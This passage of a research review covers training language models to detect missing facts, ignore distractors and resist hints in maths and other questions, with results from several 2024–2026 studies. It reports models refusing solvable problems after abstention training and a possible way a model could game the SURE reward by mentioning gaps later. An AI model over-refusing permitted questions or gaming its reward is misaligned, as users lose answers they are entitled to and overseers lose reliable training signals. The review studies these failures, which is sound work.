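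These results concern a model's doubt about its own ability. Apart from the occasional faulty one, GSM8K problems contain the information needed to solve them, so nearly every abstention in the table is a false abstention. At the highest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It would presumably have refused insufficient problems too, so high recall on them would be weak evidence that it can recognize missing facts.

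The model also applied the threshold only loosely to individual problems. At the 2.93 penalty, it abstained on 11 per cent of the problems below the threshold, which it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1 per cent of the rest. If a model learns so little from a penalty about which solvable problems it is likely to get wrong, there is not much reason to expect it to learn which problems lack a fact. But the experiment didn't test this, and it used one small model with a single run at each of the two middle penalties.

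### The reply can change while the distinction remains

Another experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov shows how training on one kind of problem can change a model's replies to another. A coding model with 3 billion parameters had to classify Python functions as correct or buggy and, for each buggy one, give an input on which the function failed. Before reinforcement learning, the model classified 80 per cent of correct functions as correct. After 30 steps of training on buggy functions alone, it classified every correct function as buggy.

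They attribute this to the model choosing from the same verdicts for both buggy and correct functions. An update that makes "buggy" more likely for one function also makes it more likely for others, and without correct functions in the training set, no updates counteract this. A maths training set is similarly one-sided if every problem has an answer. The result comes from a single run on code, but it makes the losses in the SUM experiment easier to understand.

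Such a change need not remove the distinctions a model can make internally. In another task, a model had to decide whether a goal followed from a list of facts and rules. Bottman and Oblomkov made each negative example by changing one rule so that the goal no longer followed, much as Ouyang cut the chain of prices in *TREECUT*. They deliberately rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a proof. Under unfavourable reward settings, ten trained models came to give that verdict to almost every problem.

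Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to the original model's activations. They then applied it, unchanged, to the ten trained models. The scores of the underivable problems had shifted, so the probe's original cut-off misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of them as derivable. But when given one derivable and one underivable problem, the probe still ranked them correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

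Bottman and Oblomkov describe a similar finding in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2026). After supervised fine-tuning, models became worse at saying "I don't know", but probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. If the same is true of missing facts in mathematics, much of what a model loses by training on solvable problems is its tendency to abstain, and it could regain that without learning from scratch to recognize missing facts. A small amount of SUM data restored refusals, which fits this explanation, but the model could also have learned a new surface cue.

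## Can training teach a model to ignore irrelevant facts?

After training on problems without irrelevant facts, a one-billion-parameter model wrote fully correct solutions to 82 per cent of such problems, but to only 36 per cent of problems that contained irrelevant facts. When the same model was trained instead on problems with many irrelevant facts, it scored 82 per cent on problems without them and 78 per cent on problems with them. Training can evidently prevent most of the harm from irrelevant facts of a kind the model has seen in training.

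A model trained to ignore irrelevant facts may have learned to work out which facts the question depends on, or it may only have learned to skip a certain kind of text. Skipping works just as well in a test where text of that kind never matters. A tester can distinguish the two with control problems in which text of that kind contains a fact needed for the answer. A model that has only learned to skip such text will get these problems wrong.

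### Distractors in a different unit

In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used a language model to add irrelevant quantities to school maths problems for training, and wrote the test problems by hand. Twelve large models lost about 26 per cent of their accuracy on average when the test problems contained irrelevant quantities. The losses ranged from 16 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 42 per cent for Qwen-1.5 72B.

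The researchers then fine-tuned five smaller models, either on ordinary problems or on problems with distractors. GPT-4 wrote the solutions for both, and its solutions to the problems with distractors also pointed out which quantities were irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on test problems with distractors. Simple problems take up to three additions or subtractions, and complex ones also need multiplication or division.

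| Model | Simple, ordinary training (%) | Simple, distractor training (%) | Complex, ordinary training (%) | Complex, distractor training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.6 | 50.8 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 50.8 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 62.3 | 60.7 | 19.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 70.2 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 86.8 |

The paper's headline gain of about 8 per cent means percentage points, and it covers only the three older models. Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 gained 2 to 5 points. There were only about 60 simple test problems, so 8 points is about five more correct answers.

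In one training problem, a pet shop has 600 bags of dog food, weighing 50 kg in total, and 327 bags of cat food. All the bags together weigh 100 kg. The task is to find how many more bags of dog food there are than bags of cat food. The answer is 273, and the weights are irrelevant. The instructions for adding distractors ruled out any quantity in the same unit as one already in the problem, so a model could do well on problems like this by ignoring every number that isn't in the unit the question asks for. A control could keep the same text but ask how many bags of dog food weigh 10 kg. Finding the answer, 120 bags, requires using the 50 kg.

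Some of the test problems break the rule about units. In one, Victor bakes brownies and cookies, and the question is about the sugar in the brownies. The sugar in the cookies is a distractor, although both amounts are in scoops. But the added quantities are never needed to solve the problems, so the test can't detect a model that ignores numbers too readily.

Two of the researchers also graded 310 of the machine-written problems. In 18 per cent, the added text gave a quantity that the solver would otherwise have had to calculate, which makes it redundant rather than irrelevant. In another 6 per cent, it changed the answer. They removed the worst examples from the training data.

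Anantheswaran and colleagues also added distractors to GSM8K and found that accuracy fell by up to 24 per cent. They tested ready-made models, not the ones they had fine-tuned, so the results don't show whether the benefit of training carries over to new problems. The largest losses are uncertain because the researchers calculated them by comparing their own results with scores from a public leaderboard. They tested Llama-3.3 70B both with and without the distractors, and its accuracy fell from 90.1 to 71.4 per cent when the prompt included no worked examples.

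### Distractors that read like needed facts

The GSM-DC benchmark, which generates problems from diagrams of linked quantities, is better suited to testing whether a model can pick out the relevant facts. Its irrelevant facts use the same sentence templates as the relevant ones, so a solver generally has to trace the links back from the question to tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the opening example. In a preliminary experiment they trained on problems with two to seven steps, but accuracy dropped sharply on longer problems, so they used 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps for the main experiments. The training solutions calculated only the quantities the question depended on. A two-step problem had up to two distractors at the "light" level, three or four at "medium", and five or more at "hard". The table gives step accuracy, which counts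 a solution as correct only if every step is correct.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors (%) | Up to 15 steps, distractors (%) | 16–22 steps, no distractors (%) | 16–22 steps, distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

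The model could apply what it learned to problems with other numbers of distractors. On problems with up to 15 steps, the model trained with hard distractors scored 78 per cent at the light level, 79 at medium and 76 at hard. When trained with light distractors, it scored 67 per cent at the light level and 61 at hard, a modest drop on problems with more distractors than it had trained on.

Training with distractors also reduced arithmetic errors. Without this training, the model followed the right path in 41.3 per cent of the problems with distractors but got every step right in 35.9 per cent, because it sometimes chose the right quantities and then miscalculated. After the training, the figures were 74.7 and 73.2 per cent.

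Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. The results for light and medium distractors make this less certain. Training with light distractors lowered accuracy on distractor-free problems by almost 15 points, and there is no obvious reason why a few irrelevant sentences would lower accuracy when many did not. Some other difference between the training sets, or chance variation between runs, may have contributed.

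These experiments are the best evidence here that training can teach a model to select relevant facts, though only within one artificial kind of problem. Some surface cues may still help the model spot distractors. In a published two-step example with hard distractors, both needed sentences are short, while many of the distractors add or subtract several quantities. The "out-of-distribution" problems had longer solutions, of 16 to 22 steps, but no new kind of distractor. The results therefore don't show whether the model would ignore Oliver's small kiwis, or use a discount that applied to Mia's notebooks.

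Yang and colleagues added a tree search to improve results on the longer problems. The model generates several next steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution. The search continues from the highest-scoring ones. The researchers trained the process reward model on solutions into which they had inserted irrelevant steps and arithmetic errors.

The search's largest gain was on problems with 16 to 22 steps, where it raised the accuracy of the model trained with medium distractors from 7.2 to 13.5 per cent. On the same problems, the model trained with hard distractors improved from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent and remained the most accurate. On shorter problems the gains were between 0.5 and 4.3 points. The scorer had learned to reject both irrelevant steps and wrong arithmetic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding distractors.

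### Documents that don't contain the answer

Training can also make a model too attentive to irrelevant text. Yandex, a Russian technology company, describes a case in its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). To teach a model to handle long inputs, its developers wrote questions that the model could answer from accompanying documents. When the synthetic long-input data contained only such questions, the model came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

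The developers measured this with factual questions, such as which city gave the jalapeño its name. For each question, they found related documents that did not contain the answer, and wrote four example questions that the documents did answer. The model received the examples and the test question, with or without the documents. When the documents were included, the examples were meant to encourage the model to look there for the answer to the test question too.

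Adding irrelevant documents to the questions lowered the model's score by 30 to 40 per cent. After the developers included such questions in the training data, the documents lowered it by only 10 per cent. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly without the documents would have answered 36 to 42 correctly with them before this training and 54 after it.

A model could reduce the loss by relying less on documents in general. The diagnostic can't rule this out, because its documents never contain the answer to the test question. The released model has not stopped using supplied text altogether, since it does well on other tests that require it to use a long text. It scores 64.6 per cent on one about long conversation histories, compared with 31.4 per cent for its larger predecessor. A more direct check would be to ask the same factual questions with similar-looking documents that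 do contain the answer, preferably one the model can't give without them.

### Hints about the answer

A study of hints shows most clearly why such a check is needed. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined models trained to resist suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B". A hint like this is not a fact in the problem and gives no evidence for the answer it names, so the results don't apply directly to distractors. But the researchers tested correct hints as well as wrong ones, which let them see whether training had made the models selective.

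Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without a hint. Gupta and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | What training keeps the same with and without the hint |
|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The text of the answer |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The model's internal activations |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How the model distributes its attention over the question |
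| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the hinted answer over many attempts |

Each method was applied to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a hint at the start. About 80 per cent of the hints were wrong. Every method made the models follow these wrong hints less often. In Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the hints' effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half.

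Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong hints. On questions a model got wrong without a hint, it originally gave the hinted answer more than half the time, whether the hint was right or wrong. After training, it followed both kinds far less often. The drop for correct hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. This comparison was exploratory, but the researchers had predicted in advance that every method would make the models follow correct hints less, and that prediction held for both models.

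The effect was usually large when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, and much smaller when it came after them. When the hint was at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints. The main exception was Llama trained with RMCT, for which the hint's position mattered much less. Gemma trained with RMCT also appeared to be an exception, but mostly because it had developed a preference for the letter D, which made it seem to resist hints for any other letter. It chose D on 54 per cent of questions without hints.

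Gupta and colleagues also looked at a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. They already knew that these heads passed the hint on to the answer. Resetting them to the values they would have had without the hint corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that hints still caused after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 per cent. Apparently, training had reduced the hint's influence without stopping these heads from passing it on.

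Varying the position of the hints in training helped BCT work on hints at the end of the prompt, but for Llama it halved the effect on hints at the start, and it did not make either model selective. The researchers also tried choosing the training target based on whether the hint was right. In one version, they kept the model's original answer if it was correct, replaced it with the correct answer if the hint was right, and otherwise dropped the question. The models then followed correct hints more often than after ordinary BCT, but they also followed wrong ones more often.

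### What a reward for consistency leaves out

A model can meet the objectives of all four methods by ignoring the hint. Correct hints in the training data don't prevent this, because BCT trains the model to give the same answer it gave without the hint. The hint was correct for 239 of the training questions, but BCT trained Gemma to reject it on 144 of these and Llama on 114, because their own answers disagreed with it.

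Adding facts to a problem raises a similar difficulty. Suppose training presents Mia's problem with and without the sentence "The shop is 2 km away" and rewards the model for giving the same answer both times. The answer should stay the same here, but if every added sentence in training were irrelevant, the model could earn the full reward by ignoring all additions. If the added sentence were "She has a voucher for $2 off", Mia's change would rise from $8 to $10, and the same reward would penalize the correct answer.

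In a maths problem, a solver can check whether a fact affects the answer. But when a model doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, nothing in the text may indicate whether a hint is right, so it is unsurprising that training on hints failed to make the models selective. Training on facts could still succeed if it rewards the correct answer to each version of a problem and the added fact matters in some versions. In a similar experiment cited by Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained models on hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

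### Rewarding a model for finding useful information

Another approach is to train the model to refine a problem before solving it, by removing irrelevant details and reorganising the key points. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, altered school maths problems to resemble the untidy questions that real users ask. Refining the problem first improved results by 2 to 12 per cent with prompting alone, 4 to 13 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and 3 to 25 per cent after reinforcement learning. Because refinement also reorganises the problem, not all of the gain comes from better judgement about relevance. Refinement can also delete facts the model needs, as happened with the Friday hours in the cobbler's problem.

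Lee and colleagues directly rewarded a model for choosing helpful information. Each training question came alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. The hints contained useful information, unlike the bare suggestions in Gupta and colleagues' study. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of its response. A model that ignored all added text would miss the second reward.

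The table shows results on NoisyBench with hard negatives, which are distractors that resemble the task. Each figure is the arithmetic mean of the 11 scores, not the harmonic mean used in the paper.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
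| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made two of the three models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing skills they already had. Fine-tuning worked well in GSM-DC, where the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so specialising in those problems was less likely to lower the model's score.

The extra reward for finding the right source raised scores by 2 to 3 points over the answer reward alone. Lee and colleagues also found that it reduced the share of reasoning that followed distractors. But it improved on the answer reward in only three of six comparisons on the two datasets whose questions require combining several documents, where choosing the right source should matter most.

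## Can training teach a model to recognise missing facts without refusing solvable problems?

Training aimed at this weakness raised the share of insufficient problems on which one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model abstained from 18.6 to 88.5 per cent. The model had answered every solvable problem before the training, but refused 7.6 per cent of them afterwards. Four other training methods published in 2026 also made models abstain much more often. How much such training harms performance on solvable problems depends on the reward and on the share of insufficient problems in training, and the apparent harm also depends on what the trained model is compared with.

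### What the rewards favour

All five methods use reinforcement learning on a mixture of solvable and insufficient problems, but they reward different behaviour:

- Judge-Then-Solve, by Gu and colleagues, makes the model judge whether a problem is answerable before solving it. After the verdict "UNANSWERABLE", the model has to stop reasoning and abstain.
- The SURE reward, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, pays for a correct outcome and deducts points for reasoning that continues after the model first mentions a missing fact.
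- *Abstain-R1* describes a reward for replying "I don't know", with most of the points reserved for a correct explanation of what is missing.
- GRIL, by Qiu and colleagues, turns training into a conversation. If the model reports that information is missing, it receives the missing sentence and then has to solve the problem.
- Ask-Condition-Abstain, by Tong and colleagues, ranks the responses to an insufficient problem. Asking for the missing fact earns 1 point, an answer in terms of the unknown quantity 0.6, and plain abstention 0.3. An answer that states its assumption loses 0.3, and one that silently invents a fact loses 1.

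| Method | Models trained | Insufficient share of training problems | Gaps in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mixed | Same source as training, plus four outside sets |
| SURE | Three 4B reasoning models and one 8B | 60% | Same two sources as training |
| Abstain-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | About 30% | Mostly the same sources, plus two outside sets |
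| GRIL | Qwen and Llama models, 0.6B to 3B | 50% | Same deletion method, plus outside sets |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | Qwen3-8B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | About 30% | Same method, plus two outside sets |

The rewards also differ in how sure a model should be that a problem is insufficient before it abstains. In Judge-Then-Solve, the model gets 1 point for abstaining on an insufficient problem or solving a solvable one, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a solvable problem. Suppose a problem is insufficient with probability *p*, and the model is certain to solve it if it is solvable. Abstaining then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and answering scores 1 − *p*, so abstaining scores higher only when *p* is above two thirds.

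SURE has no extra penalty for false abstention, which lowers the threshold to one half if we ignore the deduction for long reasoning. In Abstain-R1, the threshold is two thirds for a model that can explain what is missing and 87 per cent for one that can't. Ask-Condition-Abstain punishes invented facts so heavily that a model would score better by asking once the chance that a fact is missing passes one third, if a solvable problem earns 1 point for the right answer and nothing for a needless question. Models don't necessarily learn these thresholds precisely, as Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments showed.

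### Noticing more gaps, or acting on them

Training for Judge-Then-Solve starts with 1,091 example responses written by GPT-5.2. Each response lists what the problem provides, checks whether anything is missing, and gives a verdict. In one problem, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The response states that the total number of slices is missing, and stops there.

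Reinforcement learning then combines four rewards. The format reward gives 1 point for following the required layout, and the consistency reward gives 1 point if the final response matches the verdict. The task reward, described above, counts only if the model has earned both of these. The length reward adds or subtracts at most 0.1 and applies only to failures. It is higher for shorter unsupported answers to insufficient problems and for longer failed attempts at solvable ones. Excluding the length reward, a correct abstention earns 3 points, a consistent but unsupported answer earns 2, and a false abstention earns 1.

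After this training, both models abstained on more than 99 per cent of the insufficient problems where they detected missing information, which almost eliminated the detection-to-abstention gap. Compared with only prompting the models to check for missing information, training substantially improved detection in one model but not the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected missing information in 88.7 per cent of insufficient problems after training and 56.5 per cent with the prompt. Qwen3-30B detected it in 72.9 per cent after training and 72.8 per cent with the prompt.

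The explicit verdict mattered much more for the DeepSeek model than for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues also trained both models with a supervised warm-up and the length reward but without the judging step. The DeepSeek model then abstained on 61.1 per cent of the insufficient problems, 27 percentage points fewer than with Judge-Then-Solve, while Qwen3 abstained on 69.2 per cent, only 3 points fewer. They ran each kind of training once, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

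Prompting can also work nearly as well as GRIL training. On GSM8K problems with a sentence removed, Qwen2.5-3B recognised 28.0 per cent of the gaps without help, 81.5 per cent with a warning in the prompt and 88.0 per cent after GRIL training. Training made a larger difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which recognised 4.6 per cent without help, 45.7 per cent with the warning and 90.8 per cent after training.

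### Stopping when the gap appears

For a chain of thought with *n* sentences, where sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the SURE reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains. Three quarters of its reasoning came after the gap, so it earns 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 10, it would have earned 1.

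A model could raise its reward by mentioning the gap later instead of reasoning less. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that chains became shorter while the first mention stayed in roughly the same place or moved forward. The formula also gives wrong answers a higher reward if they never mention the gap. If an LLM judge finds no mention in the first 1,000 tokens, there is no deduction, so such an answer earns 0.5, whereas a wrong answer in the example above would earn only 0.125.

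The paper's abstract gives an average gain in abstention of 14.7 per cent, while its main text gives 17.5 percentage points. Chains of thought became 44 per cent shorter on average, falling from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty shortened the chains further, to under 300 tokens, but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

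It is less clear that SURE improves abstention more than an ordinary reward for correct outcomes. Three of the four models had higher abstention and answering accuracy with the ordinary reward. The exception was Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which abstained on 79.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions with SURE and 69.1 per cent with the ordinary reward. SURE's clearest advantage is efficiency, since the ordinary reward hardly shortened the reasoning chains. The prompt in both training and testing also warned that information might be missing, so the results don't show how the models would behave without the warning.

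Rewarding speed can also reduce the share of problems a model solves. GRIL's reward for detecting a gap halves with each turn the model spends on an unsupported answer. When Qiu and colleagues removed this decay, detection fell from 93.6 to 89.4 per cent and responses became almost twice as long, but the share of problems the model eventually solved rose from 61.7 to 65.9 per cent.

### Explaining what is missing

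A refusal is more useful if it identifies the right gap. In one example from *Abstain-R1*, a positive number *x* satisfies cos(arctan *x*) = *x*, and the task is to find *x*² + *y*. The equation determines *x*, but the problem never defines *y*. A response that says "I don't know" and asks for something inessential gets 0.3 points, while one that points out the missing definition gets 1.

After training, the 3-billion-parameter model refused 68.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained the reason in 81 per cent of those refusals. Most of the ability to explain refusals came from the example responses used for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Without those examples, the model still refused 65.1 per cent of the questions but correctly explained only 13 per cent of its refusals. The extra reward for explanations, which distinguishes this method from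 earlier ones, added only about 3 points, since the model correctly explained 78 per cent of its refusals without it. In a sample of 174 explanations, the language model that awarded this reward during training rejected 94 that a stronger judge accepted, and this strictness may have weakened the reward's effect.

Tong and colleagues compared their ranked rewards with a simpler scheme that, on insufficient problems, rewarded only "I don't know". On the Missing-Premise Benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 48.7 with the simpler scheme and 51.7 with the ranked one. A model that abstained on every problem without asking anything would score 50, so the average can't show that the model had mostly learned to ask. Response counts from training do show that questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some plain abstentions. The benchmark also favours the ranked scheme because it ranks responses in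 the same order as the training reward.

GRIL measures whether recognising a missing fact leads to a solution. After GRIL's training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems that had initially lacked a sentence. After supervised fine-tuning on similar conversations instead, it recognised slightly more gaps (90.3 per cent, compared with 88.0) but solved only 62.7 per cent of the problems.

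### What the gains cost

The table shows how often models flagged or declined to answer problems with missing facts, and how often they solved complete ones. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. The SURE figures are averages for the 4B models on questions from *AbstentionBench*, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises.

| Method and model | Insufficient, before (%) | Insufficient, after (%) | Solvable, before (%) | Solvable, after (%) |
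|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek 14B | 18.6 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 80.2 |
| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B | 21.1 | 72.4 | 97.5 | 88.4 |
| SURE, 4B models | 69 | 77 | 72 | 72 |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.4 | 68.1 | 48.8 | 57.2 |
| GRIL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 90.8 | 52.0 | 69.7 |
| GRIL, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 83.7 |

For Judge-Then-Solve, Gu and colleagues report scores of 86.8 and 93.4 per cent on solvable problems after training, which are higher than those in the table. These appear to be percentages of the problems the model answered, because one intermediate version answered only 76.8 per cent of the solvable problems but still scored 89.0. When abstentions count as failures, as they do in the table, the method lowered scores on solvable problems by about 12 and 9 points, instead of 5 and 4.

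Abstain-R1 and GRIL seem to have improved performance on solvable problems, but their starting models were weak and the training included many solvable problems. A fairer comparison is with a model given the same training without the insufficient problems, which *Abstain-R1* includes. Adding unanswerable questions to the training lowered the share of answerable questions the model solved from 67.5 to 57.2 per cent, and raised the share it refused from 0.5 to 20.4 per cent. Qiu and colleagues compare GRIL's performance on complete problems with that of the starting models, so their results could miss a similar loss.

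Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on solvable problems alone. It then solved 93.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 91.5 per cent after Ask-Condition-Abstain training and 88.0 per cent after training with the simpler "I don't know" reward. For Llama-3.1-8B the order of the last two reversed, at 81.4 and 83.3 per cent, so the ranked rewards don't always reduce the cost. In shorter training runs, they varied the share of insufficient problems:

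| Insufficient share of training problems | Missing-Premise Benchmark score | GSM8K solved (%) | AIME 2024 solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

Going from 30 to 50 per cent gained 9 points on the benchmark and lost 8 on both GSM8K and the AIME contest problems.

Training on a high share of insufficient problems need not produce many false abstentions. Half of GRIL's training problems were insufficient, yet its reported precision and recall on an evenly mixed test imply that the 1.5B model wrongly flagged only about 3.5 per cent of complete problems, up from 2.2 per cent. For the 3B model, the rate fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. A Qwen3-4B model trained with SURE, however, abstained on 18.4 per cent of answerable questions. The difference may be due to GRIL subtracting 2 points for a needless request, a penalty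 SURE lacks.

### When more abstention means fewer correct responses

*Abstain-R1* reports results with and without the 1-point penalty for refusing an answerable question. Removing the penalty raised recall on unanswerable questions from 68.1 to 82.4 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate on answerable questions from 20.4 to 36.2 per cent and lowered the share answered correctly from 57.2 to 46.1 per cent.

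Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions, of which 800 are answerable and 200 are not. At these rates, the two versions of the model would respond as follows:

| Response | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 458 | 369 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 136 | 165 |
| **Total correct** | **594** | **534** |
| Answerable, refused | 163 | 290 |
| Wrong or unsupported answers | 243 | 177 |

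Without the penalty, the model handles 29 more unanswerable questions correctly but 89 fewer answerable ones. Both versions get about 72 per cent of their attempts right, so the loss on answerable questions comes entirely from refusals. The version without the penalty would give more correct responses only if more than 44 per cent of the questions were unanswerable.

Total correct behaviour counts a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, but in medicine a wrong answer may be much worse. The version without the penalty gives 66 fewer wrong or unsupported answers, but also 60 fewer correct responses. If a correct response earns 1 point and a needless refusal earns 0, this version scores higher when each wrong or unsupported answer loses more than about 0.9 points.

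The same calculation changes the ranking of Gu and colleagues' methods for Qwen3-30B. The model abstained less often with plain reinforcement learning than with Judge-Then-Solve, but it also raised fewer false alarms. If the reported scores do leave out abstentions, plain reinforcement learning would give about 888 correct responses on a set of 800 solvable and 200 insufficient problems, compared with 852 for Judge-Then-Solve.

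### Hard mathematics

A model that has learned to look for missing facts might give up too easily on difficult problems. Gu and colleagues tested this with 450 competition problems from Omni-MATH, giving each model eight attempts at each problem. They used the models trained with plain reinforcement learning, not those trained with Judge-Then-Solve.

After training, Qwen3-30B solved 86.9 per cent of the problems at least once, up from 86.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 77.8 per cent, up from 76.7 per cent. These gains amount to two and five problems respectively, so they are better evidence that the training did no harm than that it helped. Qwen3's average response also fell from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens, and an LLM judge counted 40 per cent fewer instances of unproductive hesitation.

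Tong and colleagues averaged scores over eight runs on the AIME problems. Scoring only the best of eight attempts could have hidden false abstentions, because a model that refused a problem seven times and solved it once would still get full credit. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2 per cent with Ask-Condition-Abstain and 64.6 per cent when trained on solvable problems alone, while Qwen3-14B scored 69.6 and 69.2 per cent respectively. Missing-premise training can therefore leave performance on hard mathematics almost unchanged, although performance did drop with their 50 per cent mixture.

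### Gaps of a different kind

The methods create their training problems differently, which affects what a model can learn. Qiu and colleagues use premise masking, in which a program deletes a random sentence that contains a number and prompts a language model to judge whether the problem is still solvable. If the model judges it unsolvable, the program labels the deleted sentence "essential" and keeps the problem for training. Otherwise, it labels the sentence "redundant".

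In Mia's problem, the payment would be essential. The price, the total and the distance to the shop would all be "redundant", although the distance is irrelevant by the definitions used here. Because the program deletes one sentence at a time, it would never create the gap left by removing both the price and the total. The reward doesn't use the "redundant" label, so GRIL trains a model to report missing facts but not to identify unneeded ones.

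GRIL training raised detection of missing information from 45 to 71.8 per cent on GSM8K problems from Fan and colleagues, which lack a number rather than a whole sentence. GRIL models did better on GSM8K problems made by premise masking, where detection reached 80 to 97 per cent. On formulas with undefined variables, where the missing information is easier to see, detection rose from 30 to 99 per cent.

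Tong and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training Qwen3-8B separately on equal amounts of data from three sources. On the Missing-Premise Benchmark, the model scored 51.7 after training on problems from their own method, which also produced the benchmark, and 47.4 after training on SUM, the set of altered competition problems. It scored 15.4 after training on problems in the style of *TREECUT*, where the gap is a missing link in a chain of prices, and 8.7 after training with no insufficient problems. The low *TREECUT* score shows that learning to find one kind of gap can evidently do little to help a model find another.

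Reinforcement learning for Abstain-R1 used only mathematics, and the benefits were clearest there:

| Subject | Unanswerable refused, before (%) | After (%) | Answerable refused, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.4 | 68.6 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 53.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Fact-checking | 12.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| World knowledge | 20.5 | 58.5 | 21.5 | 39.0 |
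| Ethics | 8.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

In mathematics, the model refused more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones. In the other four subjects, it refused more of both. On an outside set of questions about South Indian classical music, refusals rose by 5.8 points on unanswerable questions and 3.5 points on answerable ones. Much of that change looks like a general increase in refusals, with only a small improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart.

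A model that has learned to ask for a missing fact also needs to handle replies that don't provide it. Qiu and colleagues simulated a user who answered requests with remarks such as "I don't know". GRIL training raised the 1.5B model's success rate in this test from 62.5 to 86.7 per cent.

A reply that is related to the question but insufficient may be harder to handle. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the date of the documents the models could search. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. It has a definite answer, but the documents cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. In 30 of 40 configurations, models correctly declined to answer significantly less often when they could request up to two further searches than when they had a single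 search. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent.

Some models denied that copper horse armour existed. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as abstention, because an item missing from old documents may be in the game now. Gu and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues scored abstention with judge prompts that accept a response disputing the question's premise. That is reasonable for a question about leopards with wings, but a model trained with such a judge could be rewarded for denying a fact it doesn't know.

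## How can a test avoid rewarding surface cues?

In one logic test, a simple program could tell with 89.2 per cent accuracy which problems gave too little information, by checking only whether the words of the question appeared in the text. Models can learn such cues too, so a high abstention score doesn't always mean a model can tell when a fact is missing. A tester can prevent much of this by writing several versions of each problem, so that no simple feature of the text predicts the right response.

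### Word overlap in a logic test

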